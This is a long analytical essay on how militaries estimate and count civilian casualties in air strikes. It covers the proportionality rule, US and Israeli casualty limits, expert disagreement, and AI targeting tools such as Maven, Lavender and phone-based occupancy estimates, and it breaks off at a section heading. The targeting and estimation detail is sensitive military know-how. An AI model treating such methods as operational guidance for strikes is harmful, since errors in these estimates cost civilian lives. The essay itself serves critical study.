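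Planners correctly identified the target of a June 2015 Dutch strike in Hawija, Iraq, as an ISIS bomb factory, but its contents exploded and wrecked the surrounding area. DutchNews.nl (2020), citing defence ministry documents, reported that Dutch commanders had gone ahead despite a warning that the impact could exceed the official estimate. An official commission later put the death toll at 70 or more, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike*. The American method leaves out secondary explosions, among other effects.

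Estimates can also be out of date by the time of the strike. In another coalition strike that the Dutch defence ministry investigated, aircraft hit a building seven weeks after Central Command had made the estimate. By then the ISIS members seemed to have left, and two families were moving out to escape nearby bombing. Just Security reports that nobody in the building survived.

People investigated these strikes because they ended badly, so we can learn little from them about the average error. If planners expect eight casualties and nobody is hurt, journalists and commissions are unlikely to investigate. Lewis and his co-author accept that the model may overestimate harm in some situations, in which case commanders are holding back from strikes unnecessarily.

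Khan and a sociologist had earlier carried out a less selective field study of 103 air strikes in a sample area of northern Iraq. One strike in five killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. That implies an official rate of about one strike in 155. The comparison uses the deaths the Pentagon reported after the strikes, not the deaths planners had predicted.

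Many strikes may have no casualty prediction to compare with the outcome. Khan found that most attacks in the war against ISIS were dynamic, and the teams running them often replaced the full estimate with a quick look at a video feed. Formal estimates that end before level 5 also give no casualty figure, and a fair test of those that reach level 5 would have to count the wounded as well as the dead.

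### How the military counts the dead

Congress ordered an independent review of how the Pentagon handles civilian casualties, and RAND carried it out. For the resulting report, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) interviewed more than 80 officials, military planners and staff of non-governmental organisations. They also collected over 3,000 records of assessments, investigations and strikes, and analysed a random sample of them.

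An assessment starts when a pilot, analyst or outsider reports possible harm. Staff in a civilian casualty cell check whether American or coalition forces attacked that place at that time. If so, the staff review strike logs, intelligence and video, and decide whether the report is "credible", meaning the attack more likely than not killed or injured civilians.

Video from the air is a poor way to count civilian deaths. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of operations in Afghanistan in 2010, in which assessors using air video missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them. The assessors missed them because a camera cannot see bodies under a collapsed roof. The sample is small, and investigators may have gone mainly to places where they expected to find victims.

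The same weakness appears in a Joint Staff review of 191 credible incidents in Iraq and Syria. Military sources helped identify all but 23 of them, yet outside reports accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. McNerney and colleagues explain that the military is good at noticing one or two people hit in the open or in a vehicle, but much worse at noticing deaths inside buildings, where a single strike can kill dozens.

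Reviewers then treated a lack of visible bodies as a reason to reject a report. In March 2017 US forces struck a school near Raqqa that they believed held 30 ISIS fighters. Their first assessment dismissed reports of civilian deaths because no military image confirmed them. Human Rights Watch and a UN commission interviewed local people, including relatives of the victims, and learned that civilians had been living in the school and that few had survived. The military then reversed its finding. McNerney and colleagues conclude that, in practice, reviewers often demanded positive proof, a higher standard than "more likely than not".

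Site visits can fill the gap. A team from the international force in Afghanistan regularly went to the scene, but visits were rare in Iraq and Syria. In the files Khan obtained, officials had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. The paper records were unreliable too. Staff sometimes typed strike logs by hand, and after the military replaced its system for storing strike video, one official had to fly to another country to collect a hard copy of the database. McNerney told Army Times that even the defence secretary's office had trouble getting data (*Pentagon's civilian casualty tracking a hot mess*, 2022).

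### Why outside counts are higher

Independent recorders start with local accounts. Airwars gathers reports from local news and social media, and sometimes passes details of incidents to American commands. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the UN mission in Afghanistan interview witnesses, medical staff and local officials. In Hawija, the Dutch peace organisation PAX and its partners interviewed 119 civilians directly affected by the strike and returned to the city several times. PAX's *Ten years after Hawija* reports that they counted at least 85 deaths, somewhat more than the "up to 74" that Central Command had called credible within two weeks.

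Most of the gaps are far wider. McNerney and colleagues compare these totals:

| Campaign | US-led military count | Independent count |
|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2019 | 21 killed | 490 to 1,118 killed |
| Afghanistan, 2019 | 108 killed | 559 killed |
| Battle of Raqqa, 2017 | 178 killed and 62 wounded | 774 to 1,600 casualties |

The Afghan totals differ by a factor of five, and the Syrian ones by a factor of at least 23. The Syrian comparison may not be exact, because the independent figures come from Airwars's page on the whole US-led coalition and could include allied strikes. Those strikes alone seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

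Misidentification also widens the gap, because a farmer mistaken for a fighter may be reported as an enemy death. The blog Duck of Minerva (2014), summarising an earlier report by Lewis, lists such mistakes among the reasons for low American totals, along with the difficulty of telling the enemy from civilians and the habit of assessing damage from the air.

The military has reasons to doubt the outside figures. Recorders usually cannot see its strike logs, so they may blame the United States for a bomb that someone else dropped. In Iraq, the coalition passed some reports to the Iraqi military because they matched no coalition attack. Recorders may also count dead fighters who wore no uniform as civilians. Military staff also consider how close a source was to the event and whether it has ties to one of the armed groups. Lewis and his co-author, who criticise the official totals, agree that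 independent ones can be too high.

Lewis told PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS* that the military says it lacks the resources to visit strike sites and that visits would put troops at risk. Lewis suggested combining the military's video and intelligence with what outside groups collect. That seems better than dismissing either side's evidence, since each has information the other lacks. McNerney, who examined both sides' procedures, called those of Airwars "very rigorous" and the military's "flawed by comparison", according to *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes* (Tritten, 2022).

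### Why a low count hides a bad estimate

A military can check every strike by video and still miss most of its wrong predictions. Suppose planners expect no civilian deaths from 100 strikes, but 20 of the strikes kill civilians, the rate in the study of northern Iraq. If assessors working from air video noticed the casualties in 2 cases out of 21, as in the Afghan study, they would find about two of the 20 deadly strikes. The military would conclude that its prediction was right for 98 strikes, when it was right for 80. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different wars.

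The mistake can carry over into later estimates, which Lewis and his co-author call a vicious cycle. Commanders who believe that past strikes killed few civilians have little reason to expect the next one to kill more.

Since 2019, US rules have required commanders to assess collateral damage after a strike, and analysts are meant to compare the result with the estimate made beforehand. McNerney and colleagues found that this assessment is done when someone has already noticed collateral damage, so the comparison misses deaths that nobody noticed. They recommend a short report on every confirmed or suspected case of civilian harm, stating whether planners had anticipated it and whether the cause was misidentification or the weapon's effect on people nearby. US Special Operations Command already has a database that links what staff knew before each strike, including the collateral damage estimate,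 to later evidence and allegations. McNerney and colleagues propose giving total civilian deaths as a range, which starts with the deaths that military information confirms and extends to include those it can neither confirm nor rule out.

The proposed reports would show how often strikes caused harm that planners had not expected, but not how often planners expected harm that did not occur, because a strike that harmed nobody would produce no report. To measure both kinds of error, the military would have to investigate a random sample of strikes on site, whether or not anyone had complained. If one strike in five killed a civilian, a sample of 20 would include about four that did.

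## When is expected civilian harm excessive, and can a number decide it?

Even if a commander knew that destroying the rocket warehouse would kill eight civilians, they would still have to decide whether eight is too many. The legal test is whether the harm would be "excessive", and no treaty sets a number for that.

### The rule and the states it binds

The rule comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b), reprinted in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects or a combination of these, if the harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to refrain from launching it if they expect excessive harm, and to cancel or suspend it if that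 becomes apparent later. For example, a commander who approves the warehouse strike at noon may have to cancel it at two if a bus unloads forty people next door.

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty, according to the encyclopaedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding, also applies to states that have not ratified. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, conclude from state practice that the proportionality rule applies both in wars between states and in wars involving armed groups. France voted against Article 51 when states negotiated the treaty, arguing that the complexity of paragraph 5 would hamper defence against an invader. It later ratified the treaty without a reservation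 to that article.

The US targeting manual states the rule in nearly the same terms, so people who argue about an American or Israeli strike usually disagree about what the words require.

### Which harm is "expected"?

Gillard (2018), in a research paper for the think tank Chatham House, divides the civilian side of the test into whether the attack will cause the harm and whether the harm is reasonably foreseeable. The commander has to answer both questions before or during the attack, with the information available then.

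The civilian harm a commander must weigh can be much broader than the casualty estimate. The American formula leaves out secondary explosions, but a commander who thinks a warehouse is full of rockets can foresee that they might explode. The legal test also includes damage to houses and other civilian property, which the casualty estimate doesn't cover.

Indirect harm is more contentious. Suppose a bomb knocks out a power station that supplies both an army base and a town, and kills two engineers. Three days later the hospital's generator runs out of fuel and patients die. The water pumps have also stopped, and people fall ill over the next month. Those who read the rule broadly would count all of this if the planners could have foreseen it, and some would add displacement, lost livelihoods and psychological harm. Critics object that other causes intervene as time passes, since the enemy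 may have seized the hospital's spare fuel, and that a commander cannot trace every consequence of an attack through a city at war.

That objection has some force for the illnesses a month later, but much less for the hospital. If analysts can foresee that the radar at the army base will lose power, they can foresee the same for a hospital on the same line.

The treaty also has no rule for dealing with uncertainty. Suppose planners think a house is probably empty but see a 10% chance that thirty people are inside, all of whom would die in a strike. The average is three deaths, the same as for a house where three people will certainly die. A commander could reasonably treat the two cases differently, but only if the report includes the 10% chance of thirty deaths as well as the average.

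### What counts as a military advantage?

The military advantage weighed against civilian harm must be "concrete and direct", meaning that somebody can identify it and that it follows fairly closely from the attack. Destroying forty enemy rockets qualifies, but a vague hope that the enemy will become discouraged is much harder to fit into that wording.

Lawyers disagree about some important cases in between. The International Committee of the Red Cross devoted one session of an expert meeting on proportionality to the relevance of protecting an attacker's own forces. This matters for strikes like the one in West Mosul in 2017, which aimed to kill two snipers close to Iraqi troops. If those troops' safety counts as part of the military advantage, killing the snipers is worth more than just removing two enemy riflemen.

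Criminal law sets a higher threshold. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing that the harm would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" advantage. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* stresses that the words "clearly" and "overall" do not appear in the 1977 rule. Arai-Takahashi's *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity* distinguishes the attacking state's responsibility from an individual's criminal liability. A state can therefore break the proportionality rule without any of its officers committing a war crime.

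### The reasonable commander

Military advantage and civilian harm have no common unit of measurement. Some experts read "excessive" as a significant imbalance between the two, which rules out the worst cases but leaves most of the others hard to judge. Lawyers instead ask what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time.

This standard allows for the pressure and confusion of war and for disagreement between competent commanders, but it does not excuse every honest mistake. A commander who sincerely believed a house was empty, but ignored a report of children in the garden, did not act as a reasonable commander would. The standard therefore depends on the separate duty to verify targets, because commanders who could easily have checked the facts have little excuse for not knowing them.

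It also means that a death toll cannot prove a violation by itself. Defense Daily writes that Protocol I would not have made the West Mosul strike illegal, despite the deaths. Whether this is right depends on what a reasonable commander would have found out about the people inside.

An attack can break the proportionality rule even when it harms no civilians, though such cases attract less attention. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a single rifleman in a market, expecting it to kill fifty civilians, but the market is closed for a holiday and nobody is hurt. The commander has still launched an attack that the rule forbids, but an investigation is unlikely.

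Broude and Levy (2019) note in *Outcome Bias and Expertise* that the law requires investigators to consider only the information available when the decision was made. This is difficult because of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. An investigator who has just seen photographs of the dead will find that bias hard to avoid. Broude and Levy designed an experiment to study this difficulty with laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience.

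### Does anyone have to add up the strikes?

On one view, the test applies to each attack separately. The Analytical Research and Sources Archive, a partisan collection of material on Gaza, quotes an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point arguing that only individual attacks, not whole campaigns, can be legally excessive. The treaty's wording supports this view, since Article 51 refers to "an attack".

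Suppose commanders judge, one strike at a time, that killing a low-ranking fighter justifies three civilian deaths. After a thousand such strikes, 3,000 civilians are dead, and nobody has had to decide whether that total was acceptable. Defenders of the narrow reading can answer that the military advantage has grown too, because a thousand fighters are dead. That answer holds only if the last fighter's death was worth as much to the attacker as the first, and each death may be worth very little if the enemy can easily replace its fighters.

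Even under the narrow reading, a commander has to consider how earlier strikes changed the harm to expect from the next one. If last week's bombing drove families into the remaining houses, as seems to have happened at Tokhar, the next bomb puts more people at risk.

### Why the cut-off value is not the legal test

The non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV) determines only who may approve a strike. Commanders at every level must still judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

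Suppose the NCV is 10 and a commander wants to destroy a radio relay that the enemy could replace within a day. The strike is expected to cause six civilian casualties, which is under the limit, so the commander can approve it alone. But killing or injuring six civilians to disrupt the enemy's communications for one day is very likely excessive, and if so the strike is unlawful.

Now suppose that crews in the warehouse are preparing forty rockets to fire at a crowded city that evening. The estimate is 14 casualties, and no other weapon or time of attack would reduce it. The commander has to ask a superior for approval. The superior can lawfully give it because the rockets could kill far more people than the strike would. Attacking without approval would breach the commander's orders, but the attack could still be proportionate.

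An attack under the casualty limit can also break the law if the attacker fails to take required precautions. For example, if waiting until nightfall would spare four civilians without reducing the military advantage, attacking at noon violates the duty to take precautions, even if four deaths would not be excessive for the target.

### How American commanders used the limit

Retired Air Force colonel Peter Gersten traces the practice to 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan. He was running a cell of Predator drones when one found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving a house in Kandahar. A lawyer at Central Command stopped the shot because nobody could prove that the four people nearby were not civilians. Gersten told Defense Daily that they were bodyguards.

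Several months later, Central Command held a conference to set the numbers in advance. In Gersten's account, a general with a limit of six who saw four people could go ahead, and the lawyers would have to stand down. The name NCV was in use by 2011. Figures from Defense Daily and Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) show that the limits varied with the war and the target.

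| Campaign | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily |
| Iraq, troop surge from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, troop surge of 2010 | 9 | Military Times |
| Islamic State group, most targets under President Obama | 0 | Defense Daily |
| Islamic State group, certain areas from late 2015 | Up to 10, and sometimes more | Military Times |

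Areas with a limit of 10 could be as small as a city block, and the permission might last only a few hours. The limit also depended on the target's value. Gersten said that it was typically zero for a strike on a low-level commander and would have been 30 for one on Osama bin Laden.

The figures in this table are hard to explain by any legal principle. The rule was the same in Iraq in 2007 and Afghanistan in 2010, but the figures were 26 and 9 respectively. A retired officer told Military Times that the number depended on the target's strategic value and on how sensitive the local population was to foreign troops. It is sensible for a government that wants local support to consider local sensitivity, but this has no obvious place in a comparison of civilian harm with military advantage.

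A limit of zero could be much stricter than the law. Early in the campaign in Syria, commanders identified seven Islamic State headquarters buildings in Raqqa but did not bomb them because the strikes would have killed or wounded people nearby. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general, argues that such restraint backfires by giving the enemy more time to commit atrocities. This is a serious argument against a permanent limit of zero, but it does not show that any particular higher number is right.

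Exceeding the limit did not necessarily lead to much scrutiny either. Gersten, by then a deputy commander in the campaign against the Islamic State group, sometimes needed a limit of 14 or 15 and telephoned General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, in the middle of the night. Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". This is one officer's recollection, and the need to wake a general may have discouraged weaker requests.

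The Pentagon dropped the NCV from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the military had not found it "effective or useful". The next edition of the collateral damage instruction, 3160.01C, removed the final step of the 2015 estimation method described earlier, which compared the casualty estimate with a cut-off. The 2018 targeting manual still requires commanders to refer some strikes to a higher authority.

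### Israel's order of 7 October 2023

A New York Times investigation in December 2024, based on military documents and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, made Israel's limits widely known. Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims* summarises the findings. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Hamas gunmen were still inside Israel, the high command authorised mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. In earlier operations, officers had approved most strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. They could sometimes accept five casualties, and only rarely ten or more.

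The order included low-ranking fighters. According to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, this meant forces could attack such a fighter at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of waiting until the fighter was alone outside.

A second order, issued on the night of 8 October, limited the number of civilians put at risk by all strikes combined to 500 per day. Twenty-five strikes that each endangered the maximum of 20 civilians would have reached that limit. The high command removed it two days later. Military sources described the limit as a precaution to restrict the number of strikes, while Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, said that officers might have read it as a quota. Senior officers also approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew could each endanger more than 100 civilians.

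Starting in November, the military tightened the rules and halved the number of civilians officers could put at risk for low-priority targets. According to Reuters, the rules were still far more permissive than before the war.

The Israeli military acknowledged the change but said that its forces had consistently followed the law. It pointed to the scale of the Hamas attack, the tunnels under Gaza and the use of civilians as human shields. A senior officer told the newspaper that Israel had believed its existence was in danger and needed to carry out thousands of strikes quickly, which meant giving more officers the power to approve them.

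Part of that defence fits the proportionality rule. Stopping an attack in progress can have more military value than killing the same fighter in a quiet month, so a reasonable commander might accept more civilian harm on 7 October than on 6 October. The argument is weaker for a low-ranking fighter asleep at home weeks later. The need for speed explains why more officers received authority, but it doesn't increase the military value of each target.

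The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, shows how much Israeli practice changed. Before bombing his house in 2014, the Israeli military telephoned the neighbours and struck the roof as a warning. Everyone got out, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 it bombed a house he was visiting, without warning, and killed him and 20 members of the family, among them a two-month-old baby. A warning would probably have let him escape again, so the lack of one does not by itself prove that the military failed to take feasible precautions. The remaining legal question is whether killing one commander justified the harm to the family that officers expected, and the published account does not give their estimate.

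The same gap affects any attempt to judge the campaign from its casualties. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* refers to 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as the group had recorded in any comparable period elsewhere. For the strikes on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October, it lists 126 to 143 civilians and 12 to 24 fighters killed. These figures are good grounds for an investigation, but to decide whether a strike was disproportionate, investigators would still need to know what civilian harm and military gain the officers expected.

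### Do experts agree on what is excessive?

The lack of a figure in the law would matter less if experienced people gave similar answers. In *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) tested for such agreement among 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. The full study appeared in English in *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020).

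Each participant read about two attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. The descriptions stated that the advantage could not be gained with less harm, so that people would not confuse proportionality with the duty to avoid needless harm. Participants first said whether the target was legitimate. Those who thought it was could then forbid any civilian deaths, allow almost any number, name a maximum, or say that they had no reasoned answer.

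Academics and officers mostly avoided the two extremes, which suggests that they understood the principle. They also allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. The public split fairly evenly between the extremes and a number. Among those who named a maximum, these were the results:

| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
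|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| US public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

Even within the middle half of the academics' answers, the highest limit for the headquarters was ten times the lowest. Extreme answers pushed the academics' average above 2,000 deaths and the officers' above 11,000. Fewer than 100 of the 234 officers contributed to these figures, but a larger group would not necessarily have agreed more closely.

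Expertise did not explain the differences. Lawyers and philosophers gave broadly similar answers, as did officers with and without combat experience. The Americans, however, gave higher limits than the others and disagreed more among themselves. Statman and colleagues proposed a lenient standard for agreement, under which the middle half of a group's answers should span no more than the group's median. No group met it for either target. The non-American academics judging the headquarters came closest, with a spread of 1.15 times the median, while the American officers' spread reached 5.43 times the median.

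Israeli officers were less tolerant of civilian deaths than American officers in this experiment. Four years after it was published, the Israeli high command raised its limit on civilian deaths within hours of an attack. Answers to a peacetime questionnaire are evidently a poor guide to the orders an army will give when it feels its country is in danger.

Participants also had no staff, no lawyer and only a short description of each target. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who replied to the study, suggests that some of the spread came from different guesses about how valuable the headquarters was. In a real operation, intelligence staff would narrow those guesses. Kremnitzer attributes the rest to the vagueness of the rule and to conflicting moral intuitions, which a better briefing would not remove.

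The disagreement also matters less for some strikes than for others. At least three-quarters of the officers who named a limit for the headquarters set it at 30 or more, so they would have allowed a strike they expected to kill 20 civilians. The officers would have been much more divided over a strike expected to kill 100. Two of the researchers similarly conclude that experts can reliably recognise the extreme cases and that the treaty's drafters may have had only those in mind.

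*In Bello Proportionality*, a later philosophical article on the experiment, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion: such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether the experts can give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding. That approach may help in training officers, but it gives an investigator little basis for judging a decision afterwards, because two conscientious commanders can still choose figures of 50 and 500.

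Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar who also replied to the study, would shift attention to the process: whether commanders gather the information they reasonably can, plan to reduce harm, warn civilians where possible and investigate afterwards. Cohen says that international courts have never convicted anyone for excessive harm alone, and that the few cases that ended in conviction also involved failures to take precautions. An investigator can far more easily establish whether someone checked the house or considered a smaller bomb than whether 50 civilian deaths were too many. But a force could take all these steps and still kill 200 civilians for a trivial military gain, so the process cannot entirely replace the rule against excessive harm.

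### The case against numbers, and the reply

Legal scholars who study targeting software argue that numerical limits change the judgement they are supposed to support. One reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. A commander who knows that the limit is 20 may find an estimate of 15 modest, but might have been appalled by it if there were no limit. Another reason is that once an estimate is under the limit, the attacker has less incentive to keep looking for a smaller bomb or a better time to strike. The attacker should first try to avoid civilian harm, and weigh only what remains against the military advantage.

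They also object to software that would recommend whether an attack is proportionate. The law requires a judgement about the particular attack, based on reasons the commander can defend. A model trained on past decisions could predict what commanders usually approve, but it would not supply those reasons. If earlier commanders were too permissive, the software would be too permissive as well, and its output would look reassuringly precise.

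Supporters of limits think the number makes people pause to consider the harm. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch called the NCV a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about civilian casualties. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, told Defense Daily that commanders who fight from the air are too removed from the people below and need such a check. A common limit also makes decisions more consistent, because similar estimates go to the same level of command whoever is on duty. Reviewers can also compare a written number with the outcome.

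The history of the NCV gives the critics some support. If Gersten is right about its origins, Central Command wanted a number partly to stop lawyers from questioning commanders. This is compatible with Holewinski's view, because a limit can lead officers to discuss strikes above it and skip discussion of those below it. Whether it protects civilians on balance then depends on how many strikes fall on each side. With a limit of zero, any expected casualty leads to a discussion, while a limit of 20 lets an officer approve most strikes on ordinary houses without one.

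The experimental evidence on anchoring is mixed. Statman and colleagues asked some participants about an attack that would kill 30 civilians before asking for their own limit. The figure influenced the academics and the public, but the researchers found no such effect among the officers. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because officers might give more weight to an official limit, set by a superior who has presumably thought about it, than to a number in a questionnaire.

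Woods also said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians. This is plausible, but comparing outcomes under different limits is difficult because commanders tend to raise the limit when the fighting moves into crowded cities, where more civilians would probably die under any limit.

The case for consistency is stronger, because the experiment shows how much judgements vary without a common figure. If one officer would accept 30 deaths and another 200 for the same headquarters, the lives of the people nearby depend on which officer is on duty. A limit can require both officers to consult someone else at the same number of expected deaths, although it does not settle what is proportionate.

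Commanders need a reasonably accurate estimate of civilian harm whether they apply a numerical limit or rely on judgement alone. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that the planners had used old census figures, and asked what good a limit was if nobody could trust the estimate compared with it. If estimates are half the true figure, an officer with a limit of 10 could approve strikes that endanger 20 people. Such errors are a reason to improve the estimates at least as much as a reason to abolish limits.

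A number therefore seems more useful as a signal for a commander to stop than as permission to go ahead. Kremnitzer suggests a test that doesn't need a formula, which is to ask whether we would accept the same loss among our own civilians if the enemy stood to gain the same advantage. Commanders could write down their answer and the advantage they expected beside the estimate.

Written limits have at least made policy changes easier to see. Reporters could establish that Israel's usual limit had risen from zero or five to 20 because there was an order with a number and a time on it. If the high command had only told officers to use more latitude, outsiders would have found it much harder to show how much the standard had changed.

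## How do AI tools change the estimate?

An analyst using the American method needs to know what the target is, how far the weapon's effects reach, how much floor space lies within that distance, and how many people are likely to be there. Software can now alter most of these inputs. According to HCSS (2025), a security think tank in The Hague, militaries often use decision support systems to identify people and objects, match weapons to targets and estimate collateral damage.

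| What the software does | Input it changes | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detects objects in imagery | Positive identification | People inside a mislabelled object drop out of the civilian count |
| Scores people or buildings as possible targets | Positive identification, and the choice of places to strike | A civilian counts as a fighter, and the strike gains nothing |
| Estimates how many civilians are present | Population density | The casualty estimate is wrong in the same proportion |
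| Ranks aircraft and weapons for a strike | Effects radius, and so the affected floor space | A larger weapon than necessary puts more people at risk |

Among AI targeting tools, only programs that count people change the casualty estimate visibly. The others affect it at earlier stages, so a commander who sees only the final number cannot tell if, for example, a program mislabelled a bus an hour before.

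### Finding and labelling targets

Computer-vision programs search satellite and drone images for particular kinds of object. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps uses them to find missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships, according to *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. Once an algorithm has processed an image, the detections appear on the whole staff's map. In earlier tests, the Pentagon's Maven software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps's human analysts. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it.

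All the objects on that list are military. A map that marks every suspected launcher but few of the clinics and crowded houses nearby gives the staff a lopsided view, even if every mark is correct. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a study for the research organisation CNA, found this imbalance in ordinary pattern-of-life assessments too. Analysts tend to record threats and leave out civilian and humanitarian sites, which biases them towards seeing a threat.

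Other programs help choose targets, such as Israel's Lavender, which rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group, and the Gospel, which proposes buildings to attack. Mistaking a civilian for a fighter makes the casualty estimate only slightly too low, so the error is easy to underrate. Suppose one in ten people on a machine-made list is a civilian, and planners correctly expect each strike to kill four bystanders. Over 100 strikes, they would estimate 400 civilian deaths, about 2.4% below the true figure of 410, which includes the ten targets who were civilians. But the ten mistaken strikes would kill 50 civilians and give no military advantage, so no bystander deaths in them would be worth accepting.

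### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon experiment in sorting drone footage. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of it, puts intelligence and targeting work on a single map. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, compared the system to "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Maven in detail. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around possible targets in live video, and a person checks the labels. The user then selects a target, and the system proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches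 the result on the same screen. Probasco adds that the software passes the request up the chain of command for approval and stores the damage assessment afterwards. Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

The criteria in those demonstrations do not include civilian harm. CSIS says Maven shows where civilian populations are, but Palantir's list of Maven's main capabilities has no entry called a casualty estimate. The list is incomplete, and one entry, "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution", is broad enough to include one. So outsiders cannot tell whether Maven calculates the casualty estimate or a trained analyst still does so separately with the older tables.

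The ranking affects civilians either way. Suppose two aircraft can reach a target, and the nearer one carries a bomb with twice the effects radius. A ranking by speed puts the nearer aircraft first, although its bomb endangers four times as much ground and, in an evenly built-up area, about four times as many people. An analyst who then estimates the casualties may tell the planners to use the smaller bomb, as the American method requires if that bomb would be effective, but by then the commander has seen the faster option at the top of the list.

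Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were added later. They let users question the system in ordinary language, which has opened it to a far greater range of people, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). A former technical chief of the programme told Manson that the models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns in thousands of computer-vision detections. Other tools let users analyse documents they upload. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports, citing Manson, that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day without language models and 5,000 with them.

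Anthropic's Claude was the first such model in the system. Several sources told CNN that it had flagged potential targets during the Iran war (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). In 2026 the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court, while Google, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to supply technology for classified networks.

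A language model could change a casualty estimate just by summarising intelligence reports. If its summary of forty reports left out the one that mentioned families in a basement, the analyst would have no reason to depart from the standard population density. It could also find a report that a hurried analyst would have missed. No public test shows which happens more often.

### Israel's phone-based estimate

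In Gaza, the Israeli military replaced the density table with mobile phones. The New York Times, in its investigation of December 2024, drew on 17 soldiers and officials who described the method. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks, and used signals received by cell towers to estimate how many phones were working in each. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels to judge what share of the residents remained. Officers then typically assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as its surroundings:

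people in the building = pre-war residents × share of the sector's residents who remain

In an example from Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a building that normally houses ten people should contain five if half of the neighbourhood has left.

This calculation is simple arithmetic and involves hardly any AI. Automation made it possible on a larger scale. The system reportedly tracked more than a million phones and coloured each sector on a map by how much of its population had left, according to Human Rights Watch. Some estimates also used image recognition to count people in drone footage, two people familiar with the practice told The Washington Post.

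A soldier told the newspaper about a cruder version, which analysts applied to about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. They counted the phones connected to a nearby tower to estimate how many people were in a district, then divided that by the number thought to live there. A traffic-light indicator turned green if a building's occupancy was 25% or less, and the case could then go to a commander for a decision.

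A percentage does not account for the size of the building, so the light would turn green at the same percentage for a house and a tower. A quarter of a ten-person house is two or three people, but a quarter of a tower with 200 residents is 50, well over the limit of 20 civilians that was standard early in the war. The commander may also have had a headcount, but the soldier does not mention one.

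Officers had better methods. They could hack a target's phone and listen to the conversations around it, or trace the phones of a building's known pre-war residents, which could take more than an hour. They often lacked the time because they had so many low-ranking fighters to pursue.

#### What the phones miss

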